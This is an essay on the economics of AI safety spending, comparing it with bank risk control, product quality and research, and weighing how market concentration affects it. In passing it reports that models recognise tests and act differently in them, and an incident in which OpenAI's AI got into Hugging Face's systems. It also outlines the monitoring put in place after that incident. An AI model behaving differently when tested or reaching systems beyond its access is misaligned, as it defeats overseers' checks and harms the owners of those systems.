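# Is AI Safety Spending Risk Control, Product Quality or Research?

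## What counts as safety spending and why its category matters

AI safety spending is the money, computing power, staff time and delay that a developer accepts to make harm from its AI systems less likely or less severe. The harms range from a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice to a model breaking into other people's computers. Economists have no settled category for this spending. It partly resembles the precautions a bank takes against its own collapse, which economists call prudential risk control. It also partly resembles product quality, meaning features that raise what buyers will pay. Some of it looks more like research, since it produces reusable knowledge.

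The category matters because the literatures on risk control, product quality and research each have their own results on market concentration, that is, on whether a few large firms or many rivals produce more of the spending. A government deciding whether to break up AI companies or let them merge would like to know the same thing about AI safety. Direct evidence is thin, so people tend to borrow an answer from whichever field seems closest. Someone thinking of banks will probably expect a few profitable developers to be careful, while someone thinking of consumer goods will probably expect competition to do more for safety.

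### What developers buy

The definition goes by purpose. An expense counts if the developer takes it on to reduce harm, even if the attempt fails.

Much of the effort goes into the model itself. Safety training is extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, avoid abuse or report honestly on what it has done. People or other models rate answers, or write attacks that the model must learn to withstand, and the developer trains on the resulting data. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model of who pays for such work and measures safety investment as the number of data points a firm collects for it.

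Developers also pay for testing before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes many methods, including red-teaming, outside audits and safety cases. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and look for ways to make a model misbehave. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The benefit to the developer is uncertain. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and the report adds that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

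Misuse filters block dangerous requests to a model or dangerous answers from it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards like these alongside training, monitoring and sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what a model can reach. Sandboxes count as security, as does protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found commitments on weight security in eleven developers' policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

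Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its output. Bengio and colleagues judge current techniques unreliable because they depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. For now, a developer that funds this work is mostly paying for the chance of better methods later.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the clearest account of monitoring and delay. The company published it after an incident in which its AI got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's new monitoring system runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). It passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff cannot establish within thirty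 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Delay differs from the other items on the list because no one bills for it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework* had already committed the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. How much a delay hurts a developer depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the rival developer Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. Investigating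 the incident was probably a smaller burden than the delay; experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost at $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI also said that it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Customers might still pay more, or stay longer, because the monitoring exists. There is some reason to doubt this, since much of the monitoring covers training and internal evaluation, which customers never see. If they do not pay for it in any form, OpenAI must be getting something else in return.

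### Market structure, rent and franchise value

Market structure means how many firms compete in a market, how large they are and how easily others can enter. Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. These features need not change together, and AI is an example. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra had found one large general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4, well ahead of the rest. By November 2024, the date of the market described in their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), sixteen developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI, founded in March 2023, had climbed into the top three. On a public ranking in which users compare answers, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's, so an economist would consider them close substitutes.

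OpenAI nevertheless kept a significant lead in users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra also expected economies of scale, the cost advantages of being large, to push the market towards fewer firms. The market therefore looked more concentrated when measured by sales than by the number of capable rivals. This account of the market is now two years old, and the previous one was out of date within a year.

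Rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, which includes a normal return to its investors. It often arises because a firm has few rivals. AI developers seem to have earned little rent in late 2024. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs, which rise with each additional use. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, a textbook case in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another until the price falls to cost.

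Franchise value, a term from banking, is the present value of the future rents that a firm loses if it fails or a regulator shuts it down. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) approximates it as a firm's market value minus its replacement cost. If the market values a banking company's assets at $520 million and they would cost $500 million to replace today, the franchise value is $20 million.

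The owners of a bank with little capital and no franchise value have little to lose by lending to a risky start-up. They collect the profit if the loan succeeds, and they lose little if it causes the bank to fail. If the start-up becomes an industry leader and a steady, lucrative borrower, the same owners have future profits to protect, so Demsetz and colleagues expect them to lend more carefully.

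An AI company's franchise value depends on expected future profits, so it can be large even when present rents are close to nothing. In October 2024, when prices barely covered variable costs, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $157 billion. Part of that valuation was the cost of rebuilding the company, which is not franchise value, but investors were also paying for profits they expected later.

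Franchise value also has sources other than a shortage of rivals. Demsetz and colleagues distinguish the value banks got from laws that kept competitors out of their territory from the value they got from better management or long relationships with borrowers. More competition erodes the first kind, but it may leave an efficient bank's advantage intact or even increase it, because such a bank can grow by taking business from weaker ones. An AI developer with unusually good engineers might likewise have a great deal to lose even in a crowded market. Market concentration is therefore different from how much a developer has to lose, though people often conflate the two when they argue about AI.

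### Borrowing a conclusion from another market

The usual reasoning from an older field to AI has this form:

1. AI safety spending belongs to category C.
2. In the markets where economists have studied C, concentration has effect E on that kind of spending.
3. AI markets resemble those markets in the respects that produce E.
4. Therefore concentration has effect E on AI safety spending.

Here C is risk control, product quality or research, and E is an increase or a decrease. People seldom write out all four lines. For example, someone might argue that safety is part of what an airline sells, so it counts as product quality, and that airlines and AI developers both have high fixed costs. They might then conclude that competition will affect safety in AI the same way it has affected airline safety.

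Developers of large models do resemble airlines in having high fixed costs. But an air crash kills the airline's own passengers, and future passengers hear about it, whereas many harms from AI fall on people who never bought anything. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that generates sexual images of someone without consent. The victim may have no dealings with the developer at all. If airlines spend on safety because they fear losing customers, then the two industries differ in what drives safety spending, and line 3 fails however similar their cost structures are.

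Line 3 is usually the weakest in this way, because a general likeness between two industries is not enough to support it. A comparison with banking, for example, requires knowing which features of banking make profitable banks careful and checking that AI developers share them. Deposit insurance is an obvious feature to check. Line 2 is also open to doubt, because economists disagree about the sign of E within each field. Line 1 assumes that the spending belongs in a single category. If a programme is partly risk control and partly research, and concentration increases one but reduces the other, the argument gives no answer unless we know how much of each the programme contains.

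One could skip the borrowing and model AI directly, as Tsoy does. In his model a single provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that want a chatbot for customer service. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety data, and accidents cost the agencies money. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the penalty for having too little, β measures how quickly data help, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. Additional data lower the cost by less and less, so an agency stops buying when the next data point costs more than it saves.

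Competition affects safety investment by changing how strongly an agency's profit responds to its own costs. As the agencies' services become closer substitutes, the amount of safety data each agency aims for first falls and then rises. With two agencies, this amount is lowest in Tsoy's formula when substitutability is two thirds, on a scale from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. When more agencies enter, each aims for less safety data because it earns less, but the provider has reason to invest more because one safer model serves all of them. Total safety investment can therefore fall as agencies enter a small market and rise as they enter a large one.

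Even a model built for the purpose yields no single E. Its scope is also narrower than the question of breaking up developers. The main analysis has only one provider, so the competition is among that developer's customers, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. He remarks in passing that incentives in AI safety can be structurally similar to those in information security, and his cost formula matches one that economists proposed in 2002 for security breaches. That would make information security a fourth candidate for C.

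The category matters for collaboration between AI developers as well as for break-ups. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a tension in antitrust law, which protects competition. Competition policy can encourage innovation and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from doing safety research together. If safety work is mainly research, that deterrent does considerable harm, because several firms could use one firm's discovery. If it is mainly product quality, an agreement among rivals on how much safety to provide looks much more like an agreement not to compete.

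### Sorting by what the firm gets back

Names are a poor guide to category. A developer might enter the same red-team exercise under risk, product or research, depending on which department pays. A better test is to ask what the firm gets back from a safety programme. Its private return is

private return = (fall in accident probability) × (franchise value lost + damages paid) + extra margin from buyers + later gains from the knowledge

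A safety programme's risk-control value comes from making a ruinous accident less likely, which preserves profits and avoids payments the accident would have required. Its product-quality value is the extra margin from buyers. Its research value is the later gains from the knowledge, including cheaper or better safety work on the firm's next models.

The formula is an organising device, not an estimated equation. Its terms can overlap, since an embarrassing accident that drives off some customers without ruining the firm could count as risk or as quality. Franchise value excludes the cost of replacing the firm's assets, so if a court takes those assets to pay damages, the formula counts that loss only once. The damages term covers what the firm would pay, which may be far less than the harm it does, because a bankrupt company can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover.

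In an illustrative case with invented figures, a developer considers a $100 million programme that would cut the chance of a firm-ending accident by 0.1 percentage point. The accident would destroy $50 billion of franchise value and oblige the firm to pay $10 billion in damages, so the risk-control part is worth one thousandth of $60 billion, or $60 million. Buyers who value the added safety contribute $30 million in margin, and the knowledge gained from the programme is worth $20 million to the firm later. The total return is $110 million, so the firm funds the programme.

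None of the three parts would cover the programme's cost alone. An analyst who treated the programme purely as risk control would compare a $60 million benefit with a $100 million cost and predict that the firm would turn it down. But the firm would accept it with all three parts, and would turn it down if any one were missing, even the $20 million from knowledge.

Market structure also affects the decision in this example. Suppose that new rivals reduce the developer's franchise value from $50 billion to $35 billion and change nothing else. The risk-control part drops to $45 million and the total to $95 million, so the programme no longer pays, because the break-even franchise value is $40 billion. Now suppose that the same rivals also give buyers a real choice, and that buyers favour the safer product, raising the margin from safety from $30 million to $40 million. The total is then $105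 million and the firm goes ahead. Whether competition strengthens or weakens the case for the programme depends on how the fall in the risk-control part compares with the rise in the margin, and labelling the programme "risk control" or "quality" does not show the size of either change.

The firm's decision also depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which no developer could measure with any confidence. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must. If the developer believed the programme cut the risk by only half as much, the risk-control part would be $30 million and the firm would decline. A firm's optimism about its own models can therefore affect this decision as much as the number of its competitors.

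Suppose that the accident would also do $1 trillion of harm to outsiders, meaning people who are neither the firm nor its customers, and that nobody would compensate them. Cutting its probability by one in a thousand averts $1 billion of expected harm to outsiders, but the firm's calculation includes none of this. At $100 million, the firm funds the programme for its own reasons, and outsiders benefit incidentally. If the programme cost $150 million, a firm that looked only to profit would refuse, although the programme would still avert $1 billion of expected harm to others. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a typical market failure, and moving the programme from one category to another does not fix it.

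### What each field is usually taken to show

The standard reference on banks, Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), tested whether growing competition had lowered the franchise value of American banks and so led them to take more risk. Boyd and de Nicoló's *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) reviewed the later evidence, called it "mixed", and showed mechanisms by which concentration makes banks riskier. On product quality, rivals are usually expected to compete for buyers by offering better goods, but in models of reputation a firm keeps its quality up only because it expects profitable sales later, and fierce competition can remove those profits. On research, Joseph Schumpeter is the usual authority for the view that large firms with market power innovate more, and Kenneth Arrow for the reply that a monopolist gains less from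 an invention because it partly replaces profits the monopolist already has.

| Category | What the firm gets back | Usual reading | Where the field divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudential risk control | Franchise value kept, damages avoided | Concentration raises spending, because profitable firms have more to lose (Keeley) | Concentration can also make banks riskier (Boyd and de Nicoló) |
| Product quality | Extra margin from buyers | Concentration lowers spending, because buyers have fewer alternatives | Firms may need rents to make a good reputation worth keeping |
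| Research | Later gains from the knowledge | Concentration raises spending, because a large firm can use its discoveries more widely (Schumpeter) | A monopolist has less to gain from replacing its own profits (Arrow) |

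## Safety spending as prudential risk control

A bank can guard against bad loans by holding capital or by employing people to stop its lenders and traders from taking foolish risks. AI safety spending has a good deal in common with the work of those employees and little with capital. People often have capital in mind when they compare AI developers with banks, because regulators in most countries rely heavily on capital requirements.

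### Why bank capital is a poor match

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million, $92 million of it from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders' stake shrinks to $3 million and the depositors lose nothing. If they fail to repay $10 million, the shareholders lose their whole stake, and the depositors or their insurer bear the remaining $2 million.

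The bank still has the $8 million, which it has lent out at interest with the rest of its money. Capital has a cost only because shareholders usually want a higher return than the loans bring in. If they want 12 per cent and the loans earn 8 per cent, the $8 million costs the bank $320,000 a year. A developer that spends $8 million on red-teaming no longer has that money to pay for the damage if an accident happens anyway.

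*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), by the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, distinguishes self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller if it happens, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. A sprinkler is self-insurance because it limits the damage once a fire has started, while keeping petrol out of the kitchen is self-protection. Capital is closer to self-insurance, because it helps a bank survive loan defaults but doesn't prevent them. Safety training, red-teaming and security for model weights are mostly self-protection. Some safety work does both. OpenAI's monitoring system, for instance, may stop a model before it does harm or cut short an attack already under way.

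Halving the probability of an accident reduces a firm's expected loss as much as halving the damage does, but only if the firm has enough assets to cover the full damage. Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Halving the probability would cut its expected payments from $2 million to $1 million. Halving the damage would save it nothing, because $500 million would still take all its assets. The developer therefore has a selfish reason to pay for self-protection, which makes an accident less likely, but none to pay for self-insurance, which makes it less damaging, although the public would gain equally from either.

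### What risk managers do for a bank

The closer match in banking is the risk-management department. Its money goes to salaries and computer systems, as a safety team's does, and its purpose is to make large losses less likely. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied these departments at 72 publicly traded US bank holding companies (companies that own banks). All 72 were among the hundred largest, and together they held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

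Ellul and Yerramilli gave each company a score for each year from 1994 to 2009, based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
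- whether that committee met more often than the average one

The researchers used a statistical procedure to weight the facts instead of choosing the weights themselves. The resulting index measures the standing and independence of a company's risk managers, and only indirectly what the company spent on them.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about thirteen days. For the average company this was 4.7 per cent. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a typical amount of variation, went with 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company only with itself in other years, the figure was 13.2 per cent. These are relative reductions, so an average loss of 4.7 per cent on a very bad day would fall to about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent. An index one standard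 deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 went with 10.64 per cent lower tail risk during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. Companies with a higher index also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in those years.

It is hard to know how much of this the risk managers caused. A bank that is already cautious may both lend carefully and pay its risk officer well, without the officer causing the careful lending. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole association. But they consider the two explanations very difficult to separate and warn against relying on the size of the crisis-year effects.

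Their results are also mixed on whether market concentration makes companies more careful. Larger and more profitable companies had stronger risk management, which is consistent with that view, though the effect of size levelled off among the biggest. But the very largest companies also had higher tail risk than their other characteristics would suggest, which Ellul and Yerramilli connect with the expectation of a government rescue. A merger of two big banks might therefore improve risk management but still create a riskier bank.

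Banks with less capital tended to have stronger risk management, so banks seem to substitute one for the other. A market change that leads banks to hold more capital could therefore leave them with weaker risk departments. This is another reason not to treat findings about bank capital as findings about safety spending.

### The no-gambling condition

Risk managers can restrain a bank only if its owners want them to. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) work out when the owners will want this. In their model, a bank chooses between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble earns more if it succeeds but has a lower average return. If it fails, the bank cannot repay its depositors and the regulator closes it.

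Let π_P be the bank's profit in one period if it is prudent, and π_G its expected profit in one period if it gambles. Let θ be the probability that the gamble succeeds and the bank survives, and δ the value today of a dollar received next period. A bank that is always prudent is worth

V_P = π_P / (1 − δ)

A bank that always gambles reaches each later period only if it has survived the one before, so it is worth

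V_G = π_G / (1 − δθ)

The owners prefer prudence if V_P is at least as large as V_G. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δθ) and then subtracting π_P gives the no-gambling condition:

π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × V_P

The left side is the extra profit from gambling for one period. The right side is the probability that the gamble ruins the bank, multiplied by the discounted franchise value the owners would then lose.

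Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits and no capital. Prudent loans earn 8 per cent. A gamble earns 10 per cent with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses half the money, so its average return is only 4 per cent. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If depositors receive 4 per cent interest, prudent lending earns the owners $4 million a year. Gambling earns them an average of 0.9 × (10 − 4), or $5.4 million, because they pay nothing when the gamble fails. The bank still stays prudent, because the extra $1.4 million is less than the expected loss of $3.6 million from a one-in-ten chance of losing future profits worth $36 million today.

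Now suppose new rivals force the bank to pay depositors 7 per cent. A prudent bank then earns only $1 million a year, so the expected loss of franchise value drops to $0.9 million. The temptation rises a little, to $1.7 million, because a gambling bank pays the higher interest only when it survives. The bank now gambles, although the gamble itself is no better than before. With these figures, the owners switch to gambling once the deposit rate passes 6.2 per cent.

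Competition also gives reckless banks a way to grow. A bank that intends to gamble expects a higher margin on each deposit than a prudent bank does, so it gains more from offering a slightly better rate to draw depositors from its rivals. Similarly, an AI developer could skip some testing, release its model early and take customers from developers still testing theirs.

Hellmann and colleagues use the same condition to show that capital requirements can backfire. Owners who have their own money in the bank are more careful because they would lose it in a failure. But capital is expensive, so requiring more of it reduces profits in every future period, which lowers the bank's franchise value. If owners give enough weight to the future, this second effect outweighs the first, and more capital makes gambling more attractive. They therefore favour combining capital requirements with a ceiling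 on deposit rates, which protects banks' profits. An expensive safety rule for AI developers might backfire similarly, by reducing the profits that give them a reason to take precautions the rule does not cover.

For an AI developer, the gamble in this condition is the decision to leave out a safety programme. The left side is then the programme's cost, and (1 − θ) is the added chance that leaving it out ruins the company. If damages are set aside, a $100 million programme that removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin pays for itself only when the discounted franchise value is at least $100 billion. If it removes a one-in-a-hundred chance, $10 billion is enough. The condition can therefore hold for only some of a company's safety programmes. If programmes cost the same, a fall in franchise value will first eliminate those that guard against rare accidents.

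Boyd and de Nicoló reverse the effect of competition by considering loans as well as deposits. A bank with few rivals charges higher loan rates, so its borrowers take bigger risks and more of them default. An AI developer has no borrowers, so this mechanism has no obvious counterpart in AI, but it shows how much the effect of competition depends on what firms compete over.

### The case for treating AI developers like banks

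Vipra and Korinek (2023) suggest in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that concentration may allow developers to internalise safety risks better, including accidents and malicious use. A firm internalises a risk when it bears its cost and so takes it into account. Their reason is that competitive pressure might lead developers to deploy products sooner and invest less in safety research. They also mention an argument from AI safety researchers that a small number of developers would be easier to monitor.

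Market concentration could encourage developers to take more care in at least two ways. A developer with few rivals might earn more and therefore have more franchise value to protect, in which case its profits would matter rather than the number of its rivals. Alternatively, an accident at one developer might hurt all of them, for example if governments responded to a disaster by shutting down the whole industry. With ten equal developers, the one that caused the disaster would bear only a tenth of the industry's lost profits, whereas a monopolist would bear them all. Concentration would then encourage care even if it did not raise the industry's total profits. In both cases, however, the developer internalises the losses of AI companies but not those of the public.

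Vipra and Korinek also argue that market concentration could increase the danger. A few developers earning monopoly profits would have more money for chips and staff, and might build dangerous models sooner than a larger number of poorer ones could. The revised *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) adds that concentration may reduce the incentive to take precautions, and proposes regulation to make developers internalise safety concerns. Vipra and Korinek therefore treat the claim that concentration would itself make developers internalise these concerns as only a possibility. Supporting it requires evidence about developers' profits and how much of those profits an accident would destroy.

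Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023) adapts a scheme that banks and many other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The teams that build and deploy a product form the first line and manage its risks from day to day. Separate risk and compliance staff form the second line, advising and challenging those teams. Internal auditors form the third and tell the board whether the rest of the system works. Schuett argues that the scheme could help AI companies find risks that nobody is covering and help their boards oversee managers.

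Ellul and Yerramilli's findings give this scheme some support, because their index largely measures the risk staff's standing and the board's attention. The index is connected with tail risk, which counts against another possibility they considered, that banks appoint risk managers merely to please supervisors and leave the real power with the traders. An AI company could still copy a careful bank's organisation chart but give its head of safety no say over releases.

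Schuett's proposal also doesn't address motive, since it is about organisation. If a developer's owners would gain by gambling, they can underfund the risk staff or overrule them. The three lines of defence make it easier for a company to control risk if it wants to. Its willingness to do so depends on something like the no-gambling condition, which rests on facts about banks that may not be true of AI developers.

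### Where developers differ from banks

The obvious difference between banks and AI developers is deposit insurance. Depositors who expect the government to repay them have little reason to check what the bank does with their money, so the bank can gamble without frightening them away. Investors in an AI developer have no such insurance and lose their money if the company fails, which ought to make them press it to be careful.

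However, Hellmann and colleagues found that their qualitative results also hold without deposit insurance. Owners are tempted to gamble whenever someone else bears part of the loss, and limited liability is enough to create that temptation. A company's shareholders can lose their shares, but they do not have to compensate its victims with their own money. The absence of deposit insurance therefore weakens the comparison with banking less than it first appears to, because it shifts the loss from depositors and their insurer to whoever the AI system has harmed.

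Investors do not always push for caution either. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher tail risk at banks where institutions such as investment funds held more of the shares, which fits earlier research on diversified shareholders. Some AI investors are also diversified. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral by early 2024, according to Vipra and Korinek. Such an investor would lose less than a founder if one developer collapsed, but more if an accident discredited the whole industry.

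A more serious difference is that a failure does not automatically put an AI developer out of business. In the bank model, the regulator inspects every bank at the end of each period and closes any that cannot repay its depositors, so a failed gamble always destroys the whole franchise value. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed some training but stayed in business after its AI got into Hugging Face's systems. If an accident would cost a developer only a tenth of its future profits, the right side of the no-gambling condition is a tenth as large, and even a very valuable company may find the gamble worthwhile. A high market valuation is therefore weak evidence of a strong motive for safety.

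Banks also have far more losses to learn from. Borrowers default every month and share prices move every day, so Ellul and Yerramilli could calculate tail risk for each company in each year. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes. If ten developers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe every year, the industry would have one a century on average, so a developer could not tell from experience whether its own chance was one in a thousand or one in a hundred. It can count smaller incidents instead, but these are informative only to the extent that they share causes with catastrophes.

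Even frequent losses do not guarantee that a firm will learn. The Russian financial crisis of 1998 hit some American bank holding companies much harder than others, but Ellul and Yerramilli found that the hardest-hit companies did not strengthen their risk controls more than the rest afterwards. Banks' attitudes to risk seem to have been fairly rigid, even after a costly and very visible crisis. It would be optimistic to assume that AI developers will respond better to incidents that cost them less.

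The last difference is the kind of harm. A bank failure causes mostly financial losses, though they can be huge. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses from the American savings and loan crisis at $180 billion, or 3.2 per cent of national income, and cite banking crises elsewhere that cost up to 40 per cent. Such crises also put people out of work, but money can repair much of the damage, and a capital requirement makes sure that the owners have supplied some of that money in advance. If someone designs a pathogen with a model's help, money cannot bring back the people it kills. The comparison with capital is weakest for this kind of harm, because self-insurance can do little about it and nearly everything depends on self-protection.

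### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear power is in some ways a better comparison than banking. Its worst accidents are rare and physical, most of the harm falls on outsiders, and a reactor that has to shut down earns nothing. The market structure of the American industry also changed suddenly. Until the late 1990s, utilities with government-regulated prices ran the reactors. Many states then opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

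Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at reactors that were not. The comparison removes any trend that affected all American reactors alike. She found that safety improved after the sales. Her summary for the London School of Economics (Hausman 2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure of workers to radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are uncommon. The plants were also running more, which would normally create more opportunities for something to go wrong. According to Hausman, Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that generation rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours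 a year, after the same change of ownership.

Hausman's explanation is that a shutdown became more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so it makes a large profit on each unit of electricity it sells at the market price. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each day of shutdown costs the owner $480,000, and thirty days cost $14.4 million. A $1 million repair that reduces the chance of a thirty-day shutdown by ten percentage points saves $1.44 million on average, so the owner makes the repair. A regulated utility had less reason to, because its prices rose and fell with its costs.

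The reasoning is the same as in the bank model, but competition has the opposite effect. In both cases owners take care to protect future profits, but competition for deposits reduced what a bank could lose, while the move to market prices increased what a reactor's owner could lose. More competition would therefore not necessarily reduce AI safety spending, even if that spending is purely risk control. The effect depends on whether competition lowers the profit a developer stands to lose from an accident. A price war probably would lower it, but if customers could switch to a rival within minutes of a shutdown, competition might raise the cost of every day offline.

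The evidence that nuclear safety improved is less secure than Hausman's first results suggested. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned reactor shutdowns after correcting what they regarded as problems in the data and methods. They found that the effect of the sales was much smaller and less significant, and that it became insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a short *Comment* (2019). Her results are still evidence against the fear that the new owners would let safety collapse, but they are weak evidence that market prices made reactors safer.

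They also don't isolate the effect of competition. Davis and Wolfram point out that most nuclear companies owned only one or two reactors before the markets opened, and that ownership became more concentrated as they did. A company with ten reactors can apply what it learns at one to the other nine. If safety did improve, the cause might have been larger owners rather than market prices, in which case the improvement would not support breaking up AI companies.

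Hausman's data cover minor events, and she has to assume that these go together with the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. She also says her explanation requires a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner whose reactor was dangerous but still working would lose money by stopping it for repairs. The developer of a dangerous but popular AI model has the same incentive to keep selling it unless someone can force the developer to stop.

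She also warns that the result may not hold for a plant that is about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect may skip repairs. Similarly, a nearly bankrupt bank may take extreme risks because it has nothing left to lose, which economists call gambling on resurrection. In AI, the danger may come from the weakest developer rather than the typical one. If nine developers have a great deal to lose and a tenth is running out of money, the industry's average franchise value will be high, but the tenth may still gamble. More competition could worsen this by producing more failing firms, even if the successful ones stayed as careful as before.

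The nuclear industry has an example of the $200 million developer's reasoning. *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, takes the example from Bergeron's book *Tritium on Ice*. Some reactors have relatively small containment buildings, which are meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Their owners paid for costly measures to make a meltdown less likely but were more reluctant to strengthen the containment, because after a meltdown the plant would be worthless to them whether or not the radiation escaped. An AI developer likewise has a good commercial reason to pay for keeping thieves away from its model's weights, but much less reason to pay for helping hospitals and power companies defend themselves once a thief has a copy.

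## Safety spending as product quality

Developers have commercial reasons besides fear of ruin to make AI systems safer. A hospital choosing software to summarise patients' notes will probably pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes, so a developer may spend money on accuracy even if no mistake could bankrupt it. Economists would treat that spending as an investment in product quality.

A safety feature counts as product quality only to the extent that customers will pay more for a model that has it, so a feature can be very valuable to the public without being quality in this sense. Some customers may pay more for a filter that stops a model from helping people make weapons, because they want to avoid bad publicity, but most of the filter's benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

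### What buyers can judge

Buyers can judge some features before they pay, such as how fast a model answers. Economists call these search attributes. Buyers can judge experience attributes only by using the product. For example, a law firm finds out whether a model invents court cases by looking up the cases it cites. Buyers cannot judge credence attributes even after using the product. A company can use a model for years without learning whether thieves could have copied its weights, or whether it would behave differently if nobody were monitoring it.

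These labels depend partly on the buyer and on what other information is available. A bank with its own red team can test for weaknesses that an ordinary subscriber would never find, and an auditor who publishes a credible security rating turns a credence attribute into something customers can check before they sign. Without such help, calling a credence attribute "quality" gives little reason to expect companies to spend on it under any market structure, because buyers do not pay extra for something when they cannot tell whether it is there.

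### The marginal buyer

Even if buyers can see exactly how safe a product is, a monopolist may choose the wrong amount of safety. Spence explained why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A firm that charges everyone the same price bases its decision on the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy. If an improvement raises this buyer's willingness to pay by more than it costs per unit, the firm can make the improvement, raise the price for everyone and increase its profit. The improvement may be worth far more or far less to keener buyers, but the firm ignores this because it doesn't affect the price it can charge.

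Suppose a monopolist sells an AI assistant to 100 customers and serving them costs nothing. Fifty keen customers would pay up to $30 each and fifty hesitant ones up to $20. The firm charges $20 and earns $2,000, because at $30 it would sell only to the keen customers and earn $1,500. A safety improvement would cost $3 per customer and be worth $8 to each keen customer and $1 to each hesitant one. The average benefit of $4.50 exceeds the cost, so the improvement ought to go ahead. But the firm doesn't make it, because its profit would fall to $1,800 if it charged $21, the most the hesitant customers would pay, or to $1,750 if it sold only to the keen ones at $38.

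With the preferences reversed, the improvement is worth $4 to each hesitant customer and $1 to each keen one. The average benefit is $2.50, less than the cost. The firm makes the improvement anyway, because it can charge everyone $24 and earn $2,100. A monopolist can therefore supply too much safety as well as too little, at least from its customers' point of view.

Which of these is closer to AI depends on who the hesitant customers are. If they are hospitals and law firms holding back for fear of errors, a monopolist would spend generously on accuracy to win them. If they are casual users who barely care whether an answer is right, it would neglect the customers who care more. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (2020) applies the same reasoning to accidents, arguing that firms choose safety improvements to suit the marginal consumer. A regulator cannot easily correct the mistake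 because it would need to know how much all buyers value safety on average, which it cannot learn from prices.

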